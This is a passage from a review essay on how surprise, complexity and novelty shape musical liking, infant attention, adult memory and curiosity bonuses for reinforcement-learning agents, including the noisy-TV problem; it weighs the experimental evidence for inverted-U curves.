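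Mas-Herrero and Marco-Pallarés (2025) report the opposite interaction in *Predictive processes shape individual musical preferences*. Two large samples of people chose between melodies that differed in surprise and entropy. Preference again followed an inverted U, but people favoured small surprises in low-entropy melodies and larger ones in high-entropy melodies. A model with this interaction also predicted which genres people liked and how much pleasure they took in real compositions.

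These findings are hard to reconcile. The 2025 result is what we would expect if listeners judged each note's surprise relative to the melody's entropy, so that a note with three bits of surprise would stand out in a nursery rhyme but seem routine in a meandering solo. The 2019 results look more like a fixed tolerance for surprise and uncertainty combined. The methods also differed, since listeners rated single excerpts or chords in the 2019 studies and chose between melodies in the 2025 study. The difference between the two accounts matters for filtering music by "moderate" surprise, because they would favor different notes in the same uncertain melody.

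### Beautiful, pleasant or likeable

Gold and colleagues asked about liking. Marin and colleagues wanted to know whether the wording of the question matters, because many researchers never explain their choice of word. They played 92 excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music, 15 seconds each, to 77 women with little or no musical training. Everyone rated how complex, arousing and familiar each excerpt was. One group also rated its beauty, another its pleasantness, and a third how much they liked it.

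The three groups agreed almost perfectly about which excerpts were complex (correlations of 0.96), but their other ratings related to complexity in different ways. Once the researchers had controlled for familiarity, pleasantness fell as complexity rose (a correlation of −0.26), while liking increased (0.29). Only beauty followed an inverted U, which peaked at about 4.4 on the seven-point complexity scale, close to the average excerpt's complexity. Before any adjustment for familiarity, this curve explained just 11% of the differences in beauty ratings between excerpts.

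In a separate experiment with 206 women, beauty ratings of paintings rose modestly with complexity (0.26), but pleasantness and liking were not significantly related to it. For photographs of everyday scenes and cartoon versions of them, complexity made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

The results supported one part of Berlyne's theory. The more complex people found a piece of music, the more aroused they felt, with correlations of about 0.85 in all three groups. The problem is his account of how arousal leads to enjoyment. The samples were all female, mostly young and recruited from psychology courses, so other people may show other patterns. But a theory that needs a different curve for each positive word people use to rate music is weaker than the one Berlyne proposed.

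### Fifty studies or fifteen

Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, sorted 57 studies from 115 years of research and judged 50 compatible with the curve, five mixed and two incompatible. Gold and colleagues give a seemingly incompatible summary of the same review, saying that it found the effect in only fifteen.

Korkor, Noreika and colleagues (2025) reconcile them with a breakdown of the studies in *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening*. Fifteen studies found the whole inverted U. Another 35 found only a rising or a falling line, which Chmiel and Schubert counted as half of the curve.

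The reasoning behind this "segmented" curve is reasonable. A researcher who tests only simple tunes will see the left half, where liking rises, and one who tests only avant-garde pieces will see the right half, where it falls. But if a rising line, a falling line and a hump all count as support, almost only a flat line or an upright U could count against the curve. In Chmiel and Schubert's *Unusualness as a predictor of music preference*, 94 people heard five pieces ten times each over three weeks. Liking followed an inverted U for unusualness and for complexity but a straight rising line for familiarity, and Chmiel and Schubert treat all three results as consistent with Berlyne's model or a segment of it.

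Bayes' rule shows how this flexibility weakens the support that the segmented theory gets from results that fit it. A rival theory, "mere exposure", holds that people like things more the more often they have met them, so it predicts a rising line for familiarity. Suppose a rising line has a probability of 90% under mere exposure and one third under the segmented theory, which treats rising, falling and humped lines as equally likely. Then a rising line favours mere exposure by 2.7 to 1, even though a reviewer could count it as compatible with the inverted U.

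To test the Wundt curve, researchers have to fix where their stimuli lie on it before they collect ratings. They also need stimuli on both sides of the supposed peak, with liking that rises significantly on one side and falls significantly on the other. A negative squared term is not enough, because a curve that only falls, but ever more steeply, has one too. Finding the same stimuli on both halves of the curve at once would also refute the theory. Marin and colleagues found something close to this, since pleasantness fell and liking rose over the same 92 excerpts. A defender can reply that pleasantness and liking each have their own curve with its own peak, but that would allow the peak to be anywhere.

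Repetition offers a neater test, because it moves a single piece in a known direction along the axis. Here the results conflict:

- In the second study by Gold and colleagues, liking fell over seven hearings in one sitting. The hump did not shift significantly, although the two-system model says that complex melodies should have gained ground on simple ones.
- Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, found the reverse trend, and as their title says, it held for simple and complex music alike.
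- Chmiel and Schubert (2018), in *Emptying rooms*, played people one moderately unusual piece and one extreme piece in three weekly sessions. Ratings of the moderate piece fitted the curve. For the extreme piece, 32% of individual listeners' ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale throughout. The two of them conclude that the curve may break down for extreme music.

Part of the conflict may come from the difference between hearing something seven times in a row and hearing it once a week.

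### Newer tests

Korkor and colleagues found that people liked melodies less as one note became less predictable, rather than the inverted U that the researchers had expected. They took ten short classical melodies and made 20 versions of each, changing a single note so that it became less and less probable according to IDyOM. After learning the originals, 182 people rated the versions and liked the originals best. The result was the same in a second experiment that mixed in unfamiliar melodies. Jazz listeners were less likely to call a changed note an error, but they too preferred the predictable versions.

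These results don't conclusively refute the curve, for two reasons. The original note in the first experiment was always IDyOM's most probable choice, so every change made the melody more surprising and the experiment could not test the left half of the curve. The instructions also said that a "student improviser" was playing and might make mistakes, so listeners may have rated correctness rather than how much they liked the melody. In that experiment, listeners had an even chance of hearing an error when a note's surprisal reached 6.8 bits, a probability of about one in 114. On the other hand, the melodies were simple and in a familiar style, and the researchers had predicted that people would welcome some surprise in such music.

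Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, observed behaviour instead of asking for ratings, so they could include parrots. Twelve budgerigars chose between perches, and 32 people chose between floor mats. Landing on a perch or stepping on a mat triggered either a rapid series of tones or silence. One type of sequence repeated a ten-tone pattern throughout, another changed the pattern after every four repetitions, and the third was random. They averaged 0.35, 1.87 and 3.5 bits of surprisal per tone, respectively.

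| Sound | Budgerigars, seconds per visit | People, seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 129 | 5.9 |
| Same pattern throughout | 94 | 5.5 |
| Pattern that changes | 109 | 6.3 |
| Random tones | 79 | 6.1 |

Among the sounds, both species stayed longest with the changing pattern, but for the people its lead over random tones was less than a fifth of a second. The birds stayed even longer with silence, which has less arousal potential than any of the sequences. With silence included, their curve starts high, drops, rises and drops again, which doesn't match Berlyne's. The birds' results may only mean that budgerigars dislike synthetic tones, some less than others.

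### When novelty is worth seeking

The two-system model describes a hump-shaped curve but doesn't explain what purpose it serves. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) proposes that people are curious about whatever will most improve their ability to respond well in the future. On this account, the value of encountering something again is the improvement it brings multiplied by the chance of needing that knowledge later.

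Suppose a learner starts out certain to get an item wrong, and each encounter removes 30% of her remaining chance of error. The first encounter improves her chance of a right answer by 30 percentage points, the second by 21, and each later one by less still. If every item is equally likely to come up again, as in an exam with randomly chosen questions, only this gain matters, and she should prefer the items she has met least.

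Now suppose that her chance of meeting something again is proportional to how often she has met it. Her gain then has to be multiplied by the number of past encounters.

| Times met before | Gain from one more encounter (points) | Gain × times met |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 8 |

The middle column falls all the way, which is a preference for novelty. The last column is an inverted U, and it applies to someone learning a foreign language. She already knows the most common words, and a word she has never met in a thousand pages is probably too rare to be worth learning, so the best words to study are the half-familiar ones.

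The numbers are invented, but the dependence on future need is central to the theory. *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity Through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity* uses this dependence to combine two rival views, one that the most novel and uncertain things provoke curiosity and the other that moderately uncertain things do. In the 2017 experiments, the relationship between people's curiosity and their confidence changed with the environment, as the model predicted. The theory has an advantage over the segmented curve because it predicts when the hump should vanish.

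The formula explains curiosity but not enjoyment, and people can be very curious about something they don't enjoy. It also assumes that each encounter teaches something, so a learner has to find out that television snow is unlearnable before the formula predicts that she will avoid it.

### Liking and learning

Many of these researchers interpret the hump as a sign of learning. Gold and colleagues relate musical pleasure to "the intrinsic reward of learning", reasoning that listeners can learn nothing from a wholly predictable tune and cannot understand a random one. A similar shape appears in how long infants look at events of varying predictability, and in some results on which text is best for training language models. But the music studies measured only what listeners felt, not whether they learned anything.

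One difficulty is that surprisal, the curve's horizontal axis, does not separate learnable material from noise, so two melodies at the same point on the curve could differ completely in what a listener can learn from them.

Gold and colleagues found no significant difference in how liking for simple and complex melodies changed over seven hearings. This makes the learning account harder to defend, because if listeners enjoyed a melody for what they were still learning from it, they should have tired of the simple ones within a few hearings and of the complex ones later. With 12 melodies and 27 people, though, the study could have missed a small difference.

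*Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* links learning and liking most directly, in nine studies with 1,185 adults. The researchers wrote melodies in a scale that belongs to no established musical culture, so that everyone began as a novice. People quickly learned its structure and came to like the melodies that fitted it and that they had heard more often. They had the least left to learn from these melodies, so a listener who chose music by these ratings would keep replaying what she had already learned.

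## Experiments on what people look at and remember

Infants and monkeys cannot rate how much they like something, but researchers can measure where they look. Researchers can also test adults' memory. The two methods produce nearly opposite results for moderate novelty. In some experiments, infants look longest at moderately surprising events, while adults best remember the things they expected most and least.

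### Where viewers' eyes go

Itti and Baldi tested whether Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in an observer's beliefs, predicts where people look. Eight adults watched clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television broadcasts while a camera tracked one eye. The 50 clips lasted about 25 minutes in total, and four people watched each one. The eight viewers made 10,192 saccades in all, which are quick jumps of the eye from one point to another.

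A computer model gave each part of each frame a surprise score. It ran small patches of the picture through 72 simulated detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion, and kept a probability distribution over simple descriptions of each patch. The score measured how much a new frame changed that distribution.

The viewers aimed 72% of their saccades at places with above-average surprise. This share rose to 76% for targets that at least two of the four viewers chose, 80% for at least three, and 84% for all four.

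Itti and Baldi do not report how often random gaze would land on places with above-average surprise, so the 72% has no direct baseline. If half the screen were above average, random gaze would reach 50%. The true baseline was probably lower, because their surprise maps had low values except at a few hot spots, which pull the average above the typical value.

They did compare people with random gaze in another way. For each saccade, they recorded the surprise score where the eye landed and the score at a random point on the screen. They then measured the KL divergence between the two sets of scores, which would be zero if surprise had no bearing on gaze. They did the same for five other measures:

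- Surprise scored nearly 20% higher than the runner-up, saliency, which marks places that stand out from their surroundings.
- It scored 60% higher than local entropy, which here means how varied the pixels are within a small patch of a single frame.
- A map made from the gaze of the other three viewers scored higher than surprise, so the model missed some of what the viewers' choices had in common.

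Bayesian surprise and saliency differ when something keeps changing without becoming informative. A light that blinks steadily against a still background continues to stand out, and a shower of randomly coloured pixels continues to activate every detector, but neither changes the model's beliefs for long. Itti and Baldi describe this as a property of their measure. They did not show people such a shower, so we cannot tell from the gaze data whether viewers lose interest in it as fast as the model's surprise fades, and adults in some exploration experiments seek out random outcomes.

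The model measures only low-level surprise in the image. It contains no information about football, for example, so a goalkeeper running upfield scores no higher than any other player making the same movement. The random baseline is also easy to beat. Viewers tend to look at the middle of the screen, where camera operators tend to put the action, so any measure that is high there will beat points scattered evenly over the picture. This would inflate the scores of all measures that respond to action, though it doesn't obviously explain why surprise beat saliency and motion.

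### Infants and the Goldilocks effect

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, proposed that infants prefer events that are neither too predictable nor too surprising, rather than always preferring the most improbable one. In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven to eight months watched animations of cartoon boxes. A box opened and closed every two seconds. The first opening always revealed a toy, and after that the chance of seeing the toy ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the box. The animation ran until the infant looked away for a full second or 60 seconds had passed.

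The researchers measured how surprising each reveal was with an ideal observer, a model that learns as well as the evidence allows. It starts by treating the toy and the empty box as equally likely, then updates on what the infant has seen by adding one to the count of each outcome and taking the proportions. If the toy has appeared ten times out of ten, the model gives it a probability of 11/12 of appearing again, a surprisal of 0.13 bits. An empty box has a probability of 1/12 and a surprisal of 3.6 bits.

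Infants were most likely to look away at events with very low or very high surprisal, and least likely at about 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of 42%. The model gives a similar probability, 3/7, to a box being empty next time if it has shown the toy three times and been empty twice.

The effect was weak. An increase of one standard deviation in squared surprisal, the term that captures the bend in the curve, raised the rate of looking away by 5%, with a p-value of 0.049. The researchers also used an automatic procedure to choose which variables to include, which tends to make p-values too low, and they treated each infant's many trials as if they came from different infants.

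A second experiment gave stronger results. Thirty infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy, and one toy popped up at a time. The same term raised the rate of looking away by 31% (p = 0.013), and by 43% (p = 0.00002) when the model also took account of which toy had come just before. The infants seemed to be tracking the order of events as well as how common each one was. In the version that ignored order, the curve was lopsided, with infants looking away more readily from predictable events than from surprising ones.

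In both experiments, the researchers discarded more than a fifth of the trials because the eye-tracker lost track of the infant's eyes, usually when a waving arm blocked them. They also dropped the few trials that held attention best, in which the infant watched for the whole minute.

*Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information* (Wu, Blanchard and colleagues, 2022) reports the same preference in rhesus monkeys, which had no task and received no reward for looking.

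Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid very surprising events because these may be unlearnable. But surprisal is a poor guide to whether an event is learnable. A box that shows its toy at random half the time behaves like the fair coin in the earlier example, so even after a minute of reveals, the next one has a surprisal of about 1 bit. That is close to the level infants prefer, so an infant who followed the curve would keep watching with almost nothing left to learn.

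### Looking without a hump

A rival account assumes that infants look at something for as long as they expect to learn from it. *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults* presents the model RANCH (Rational Action, Noisy Choice for Habituation). Habituation is the decline in interest when something repeats, and dishabituation is the recovery of interest when something new replaces it.

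RANCH models looking as a series of noisy glimpses, each of which updates the model's beliefs about what the animal on the screen looks like. Before each new glimpse, the model compares the information it expects to gain with a fixed amount that represents the gain from looking elsewhere. The smaller the expected gain, the more likely the model is to look away. Because each glimpse is noisy, further glimpses still provide information, which explains why people look at a still picture for more than an instant. The model works on the actual images, after a standard image-recognition network has processed them.

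The researchers registered their plans before running the experiments. They tested 103 infants aged seven to ten months over video calls. Each infant saw a cartoon animal up to nine times, for five seconds each time, and then either the same animal or a new one. They also showed similar sequences to 470 adults, who pressed a key to move on at their own pace.

Interest in the familiar animal fell steadily with more exposures rather than following an inverted U, and after eight or nine exposures infants looked longer at a new animal. Neither infants nor adults ever preferred the familiar animal, even after brief exposure.

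The researchers also ran RANCH with different rules for when to stop looking. Expected information gain and Bayesian surprise fitted the data about equally well, and surprisal fitted worse for both infants and adults. The surprisal version went wrong mainly on familiar animals. Like tosses of a fair coin, noisy glimpses of an animal remain somewhat unpredictable however well the viewer knows the animal, and surprisal counts that unpredictability.

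A model with several adjustable settings can fit one set of data by luck, so the researchers tested RANCH on a new experiment without changing its settings. In this experiment, 123 infants saw one animal eight or nine times, followed by the same animal in a new pose, a different animal, two copies of the animal, or a vegetable or fruit. Infants tended to look longer at bigger changes and barely reacted to a new pose. RANCH accounted for 66% of the variation in infants' average looking times and 72% in adults'. It underestimated infants' interest in seeing two animals instead of one, perhaps because it was built to represent single objects.

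These results do not refute the Goldilocks effect. The researchers tried to build a version of it that could compete with RANCH on the same images, but gave up because its curve could take too many shapes. The stimuli also differed from Kidd's. A new cartoon animal is unexpected after nine showings of another, but it is easy to take in, so every picture in the RANCH experiments might lie on the rising side of Kidd's curve. This explanation resembles the segmented Wundt curve in music research, and is as hard to refute unless researchers specify in advance the level of surprise at which attention should start to fall.

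Whether infants show a preference for the familiar may also depend on the material. The same paper cites meta-analyses in which infants hearing words in their native language prefer familiar ones throughout the first year, while infants learning made-up words prefer new ones. Dubey and Griffiths' theory of curiosity would predict this, since an infant will hear the words of her own language again.

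### Following what can be learned

Infants could avoid getting stuck on random events by attending to their own learning progress. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* gives the pattern of raindrops as an example of such an event.

Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, tested this with an ideal learner like the one Kidd used. They measured how quickly infants moved their eyes to a stimulus, how long they looked at it, and how long they kept watching the sequence. The surprise of each stimulus, the overall predictability of the sequence and the infants' progress in learning it helped explain these behaviours.

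Researchers who study infant attention often calculate "learning progress" as Bayesian surprise, but the two can differ, as they did for the learner whose beliefs about a fair coin kept changing without improving her forecasts.

Infants may also learn which parts of a sequence tend to be informative. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* describes an experiment in which infants saw many sequences, and the first few items of each were the most useful for predicting the rest. An infant who noticed this should look longer at the early items and be readier to look away from the later ones. The researchers concluded that infants learned to give the later evidence less weight. An infant's interest in an item may therefore depend on her experience of similar sequences as well as on the item itself.

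### Waiting for ManyBabies 5

Single laboratories usually test a few dozen infants, too few to settle when babies prefer the new to the familiar. ManyBabies, an international consortium of infant laboratories, has designed a study to address this question by testing Hunter and Ames's influential model, in which infants first prefer what they have begun to know and switch to novelty once they know it well.

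*ManyBabies 5* predicts that infants' preference for novelty will be stronger after longer familiarisation, at older ages, and for simpler stimuli. The plan called for at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months, in about 40 laboratories, to look at fractals and "fribbles", which are computer-generated creatures with heads, legs and tails. A simple fribble has one appendage and a complex one has four, so the researchers fixed the complexity of each stimulus before measuring the infants' interest.

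The team had planned to finish collecting data in June 2024 but has not yet published results. Lancaster University's project record listed the work as active until August 2026. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) gave results for the consortium's first four projects and described the fifth, which addresses this question, as ongoing.

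The consortium's earlier projects are a reason for caution about all looking studies. The consortium confirmed that infants prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with babies, but several later projects found no effect or the opposite of the predicted one. McMillan and colleagues add that larger samples do not make the measurement of any one infant more reliable. They also note that a longer look could mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference, and that experiments rarely distinguish among these.

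### A gate into memory

People don't remember everything they look at. In 2005 the neuroscientists John Lisman and Anthony Grace proposed that novelty also controls what enters long-term memory. On their account, the hippocampus, a brain region needed to form memories of events, compares incoming information with what it has stored. When the two don't match, it signals the midbrain, where cells release dopamine back into the hippocampus. The dopamine strengthens the changes in connections between nerve cells that preserve the memory.

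Some evidence supports the comparison step. *Predictions and declarative memory encoding* (Raykov, Gurunandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging study in which Kumaran and Maguire showed people four objects in order and then the same four again. Activity in the hippocampus was greater when the third object in the repeat was the wrong one. The study did not test whether people remembered the wrong object better, so it supports a novelty detector but does not test the gate.

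Memory experiments offer more direct support. Since the 1930s psychologists have known that people tend to recall the odd item in a list, such as a potato among fruits. But people also often remember things well because they fit what they already know, so novelty isn't the only thing that helps information get into memory.

In the best-known demonstration, reported by Dorothy Tse, Richard Morris and colleagues in 2007, rats that had spent weeks learning where in an arena to find food of different flavours could then learn new pairs of flavour and place in a single trial. Such an organised set of expectations about a familiar situation is called a schema. Raykov and colleagues note that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, removes the advantage that a schema gives rats in learning places.

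### Twenty objects in a virtual kitchen

Some studies found better memory for unexpected events, while others found better memory for expected ones. A theory called SLIMM (schema-linked interactions between medial prefrontal and medial temporal regions) combines these findings. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex quickly absorbs events that fit a schema, while the hippocampus stores a snapshot of events that violate one. Events in between benefit from neither process, so memory should be worst for them.

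Quent, Greve and Henson (2022), in *Shape of U*, tested how expectations affect memory for where objects are, in four experiments with 137 adults. Three of the experiments were preregistered. Participants wore virtual-reality headsets and spent 45 seconds in a kitchen containing 20 objects. For example, a kettle might be on the counter, on the table or on top of a bin. The researchers then emptied the room and asked participants to put each object back. Participants later rated how expected each location was, from −100 to +100, so the analysis used each person's own expectations.

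Guessing can inflate memory scores for objects in expected places. Someone who has forgotten where the kettle was will put it on the counter, and will be right whenever it was there. The pilot data clearly show this bias, as the places people wrongly chose had an average expectedness rating of +41, against +3 for the places they chose correctly. The researchers therefore added a test in which participants had to pick the right location from three that were about equally expected, so that knowing about kitchens could not help them.

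People remembered locations at both extremes better than those in the middle. The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than another. The combined evidence favoured a U shape over no U shape by 387 to 1 when people put objects back, and by 13 to 1 when they chose among three locations.

The second figure is less secure than it looks, because the largest experiment, with 72 people, leaned slightly the other way on that test when analysed on its own, by a little under 3 to 1. The researchers also fitted separate lines to the two halves of the curve, as a test of the Wundt curve should. When people put objects back, memory improved reliably towards both ends. In the three-way choice, the improvement towards unexpected locations fell short of the standard the researchers had set.

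Raykov and colleagues later found the U shape in 46 adults across two tasks. One used pictures of rooms with objects in expected or unexpected places, such as a toothbrush on a sink or on a bin. The other used idioms with either their usual ending or an unexpected one, such as "Don't count your chickens before they cook". SLIMM predicts that the hippocampus contributes more to memory for unexpected things and the prefrontal cortex more to memory for expected ones, but brain scans taken during learning showed neither pattern. The study could have missed a small effect, though the researchers had calculated that 34 people would give an 80% chance of detecting a medium one.

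### The shape depends on the test

The U-shaped pattern does not always appear. In *Dissociable effects of schema congruency on item recognition and source memory*, Yacoby, Greve and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people scenes containing an object that either belonged there, such as a tennis ball on a tennis court, or did not, such as a bear on the court. Participants rated each object from highly expected to highly surprising and later took memory tests.

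When people were asked whether they had seen an object before, they did better only on the expected objects. When they were asked whether the object had been expected or surprising in its scene, they did better on clearly expected and clearly surprising objects than on those in between. The researchers think people had mentally tagged the clear cases as "expected" or "surprising" and could retrieve the tag later, but that the tag was weak for unclear cases, so people had to work out which scene the object belonged to.

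Working backwards in this way may also explain why some earlier studies found that people simply remembered items better the more expected they were. A participant who sees chalk and thinks of a classroom may then recall the classroom picture she studied. This strategy doesn't help her with a soup ladle that she saw with a tennis court. A test that allows it therefore raises scores for expected items and can hide an advantage for surprising ones.

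### Why looking and remembering differ

Kidd's infants looked longest at moderately predictable events, whereas Quent's adults remembered moderately predictable items least. Both papers describe a U-shaped curve, but Kidd's plots the probability of looking away, and Quent's plots memory, so only the memory result is the inverse of the Wundt curve, which is an inverted U.

Adding two separate benefits can easily produce a U-shaped curve. In these invented numbers, surprise and existing knowledge each improve memory. Berlyne's hump-shaped curve came from subtracting aversion from pleasure.

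| How expected | Boost from surprise | Help from existing knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| −50 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| +50 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| +100 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The dip in the middle appears because the two benefits are concentrated at opposite ends. If both changed at a steady rate, their sum would be a straight line. A test that lets people reason from the object to its usual scene increases the values in the third column, which could turn the U into a simple rise like the one Yacoby and colleagues found for recognising objects.

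Unlike remembering, looking is a decision about what to do next. A person who sees the kettle on the counter can look away at once, since another second would tell her little. She may still remember where it was, because her knowledge of kitchens supplies most of the information. If she would have given the counter a probability of 1/2, the kettle's location takes only 1 bit to store, compared with 6 bits for a place with a probability of 1/64. Short looks can therefore go with good memory when objects are where people expect them.

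At the high end of surprise, the experiments differ in what they count as surprising. A kettle on a bin is improbable but makes immediate sense, and a person can describe it in a few words. In Kidd and colleagues' study, infants met the most surprising events in a sequence whose rule they were still working out, so a surprise might have meant that there was no rule to find. Adults' memory would presumably fail too if the material were meaningless. For example, people don't remember individual frames of television static, although each one is extremely improbable.

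Attention could also explain part of the memory result. People in the virtual kitchen could look wherever they liked for 45 seconds, and may have looked longer at surprising objects such as the kettle on the bin. Quent and colleagues did not track eye movements. If extra looking was the cause, the gaze and memory results agree for surprising objects and differ only for expected ones.

The advantage for expected objects is harder to justify in a filter, since a learner could save space by not storing what she could guess. But in the three-way test, people could not have used their expectations to guess the right place, because all three places were about equally expected. Choosing correctly took up to 1.58 bits of information from having seen the kitchen, and people still did better with expected places than with those that were neither expected nor unexpected. Their existing knowledge seems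 to have helped them remember a detail that they could not have inferred from it.

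## Exploration experiments where part of the world is noise

In the looking and memory experiments, the researchers mostly decided what people would see. An explorer has to choose where to go next, and a poor rule for choosing can keep it in one place for good. Researchers study this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Rewards are often rare. An agent in a maze may earn nothing until it reaches the exit, so it gets no sign of whether its early moves were good ones. Designers therefore add an "intrinsic" reward, which the program calculates for itself when it meets something new:

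total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how heavily newness weighs against the task. The designer also has to define "new", and four definitions dominate the field.

### Four ways to pay for novelty

The simplest one counts visits. If the agent has been in a situation N times, a common choice is

count bonus = 1 / √N

so the tenth visit earns about a third as much as the first. Plain counting fails when every camera image differs slightly from the last, because N never rises above one. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a "pseudo-count", which they inferred from a program that predicts images. If the program gives an image a probability of p before seeing it and p′ afterwards, the pseudo-count is p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p). A familiar image barely shifts the prediction, so p′ − p is tiny and the pseudo-count is large.

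Prediction error pays the agent for being wrong. The agent learns a model that predicts what will follow each action, and its reward is the surprisal of what does follow:

error bonus = −log p(what happened, given the situation and the action)

Agents that work with images often use the distance between the predicted image and the real one instead.

Information gain pays for a change in the agent's beliefs about its world's dynamics, meaning the rules for what follows what:

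belief bonus = KL divergence of the beliefs after the observation from the beliefs before it

This is Bayesian surprise, though papers on exploring agents nearly always call it "information gain". Learning progress pays for improvement in the model, measured on what has just happened:

progress bonus = error of the old model − error of the updated model

In papers from 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed two ways to reward an agent for exploring. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), by Augustine Mavor-Parker and colleagues, he first rewarded prediction error directly. This went wrong in environments with random parts, where the error never shrinks, so he switched to rewarding progress, defining as interesting whatever the agent is getting better at predicting.

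*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a picture of 200 black or white dots. In one half of the grid, a cell's picture never changes. In the other half, the program redraws the dots at random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for error had an average prediction error of 7.11 on the unchanging half. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every dot would give an error of 7.07, so the agent had learned nothing there. The agent rewarded for improvement had an average error of 2.94 on the same half.

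### A screen with eight pictures

This attraction to endless random signals is called the noisy-TV problem. Suppose a maze contains a screen that shows one of eight equally likely pictures each time the agent presses a button. At first the agent treats every possible set of probabilities for the eight pictures as equally plausible. The table gives the agent's reward for the next picture under each rule, assuming all eight pictures have come up equally often so far.

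| Earlier views | Surprisal (bits) | Count bonus | Bayesian surprise (bits) | Learning progress (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.056 | 0.11 |
| 800 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Surprisal stays at 3 bits because the agent's forecast of one in eight for each picture was right from the start, so learning can't improve it. Bayesian surprise falls because the agent has less and less to learn about the eight probabilities. They must add up to one, so only seven can vary freely. After n views, each of the seven contributes about 1/(2n) nats to the Bayesian surprise of the next picture, for a total of roughly 7/(2n) nats. (A nat is 1.44 bits.) Between the thousandth view and the millionth, an agent rewarded for surprisal receives about 3 million bits of reward, and one rewarded for Bayesian surprise receives about 35.

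In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove that, as with the suspicious coin, an exploring agent's expected surprisal is its expected information gain plus irreducible noise. After 800 views of the screen, the expected information gain is 0.006 bits and the noise is 2.994 bits. They also show that when trials do not affect one another, as here, learning progress is on average at least as large as information gain, and both shrink to zero as the agent learns. In the table, learning progress is up to twice the Bayesian surprise.

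The count bonus also falls, but slowly, and only because the same eight pictures repeat. Television static never repeats a frame, so under a plain count every frame is a first visit and earns the full bonus. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) makes the same distinction between a television that flips among a few preset images and one that shows an infinite series of new ones. An agent that ignores the first kind can still get stuck watching the second.

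### From VIME to random network distillation

*VIME* (Variational Information Maximizing Exploration), by Rein Houthooft and colleagues (2016), rewards an agent for Bayesian surprise. The agent's model of the world is a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights. The agent's bonus is the KL divergence between its approximate posteriors after and before each observation. On a range of simulated control tasks, VIME did significantly better than rule-of-thumb exploration methods. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), Hou, An and Du judge that methods of this kind need a lot of computation and are hard to scale to visual settings such as Atari games or robotics.

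In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), Deepak Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for prediction error, which is easier to compute than information gain. They recognized that an agent rewarded for pixel errors would watch leaves moving in a breeze forever, because the motion is nearly impossible to predict pixel by pixel. They considered rewarding learning progress but wrote that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. Instead, they had the agent predict only those features of the scene that it could affect or that could affect it, so the leaves no longer added to the reward.

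Predicting only the features an agent can control does not filter out noise that the agent can affect. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents that predicted controllable features and for agents that predicted random ones, though some agents eventually reached the maze's reward consistently in long runs.

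Later in 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues) changed what the agent has to predict. Burda and colleagues froze a neural network with random settings and trained a second network to predict its output for each image. The bonus is the second network's error. The frozen network always gives the same output for the same image, so the second network could in time learn all eight outputs for the eight-picture screen, and the bonus there would fade. With this bonus, an agent scored above the average human on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are so far apart that most agents score nothing, and it occasionally completed the first level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to beat the average human there without demonstrations or access to the game's hidden state.

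### Remedies and their prices

Static still attracts an agent that uses random network distillation, because the second network has not seen each new frame before. *Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) proposed rewarding "surprise novelty" instead of surprise. The agent stores its past prediction errors in a memory and tries to reconstruct each new error from them. The bonus is the size of the reconstruction error, so an agent that keeps making the same kind of prediction error gets little reward.

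The test used a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch static at any moment. Adding the memory raised the score of random network distillation by around 25%, to about 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent with no curiosity bonus scored 0.85, and every other kind of curiosity bonus scored lower than that. Static was still more rewarding to the agent with the memory than anything else in the maze, though by a smaller margin.

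In three other small grid worlds the memory usually helped, in one case raising the average return from −14 to 71 on a scale where 100 is best. But in a world with lava, where the most unpredictable places are also deadly, three of the four curious agents scored below the agent without curiosity even with the memory. On *Montezuma's Revenge* the memory raised the score from 2,475 to 5,187 in 50 million frames of play. It lengthened a run of 200 million frames only slightly, from 26.4 hours to 28.

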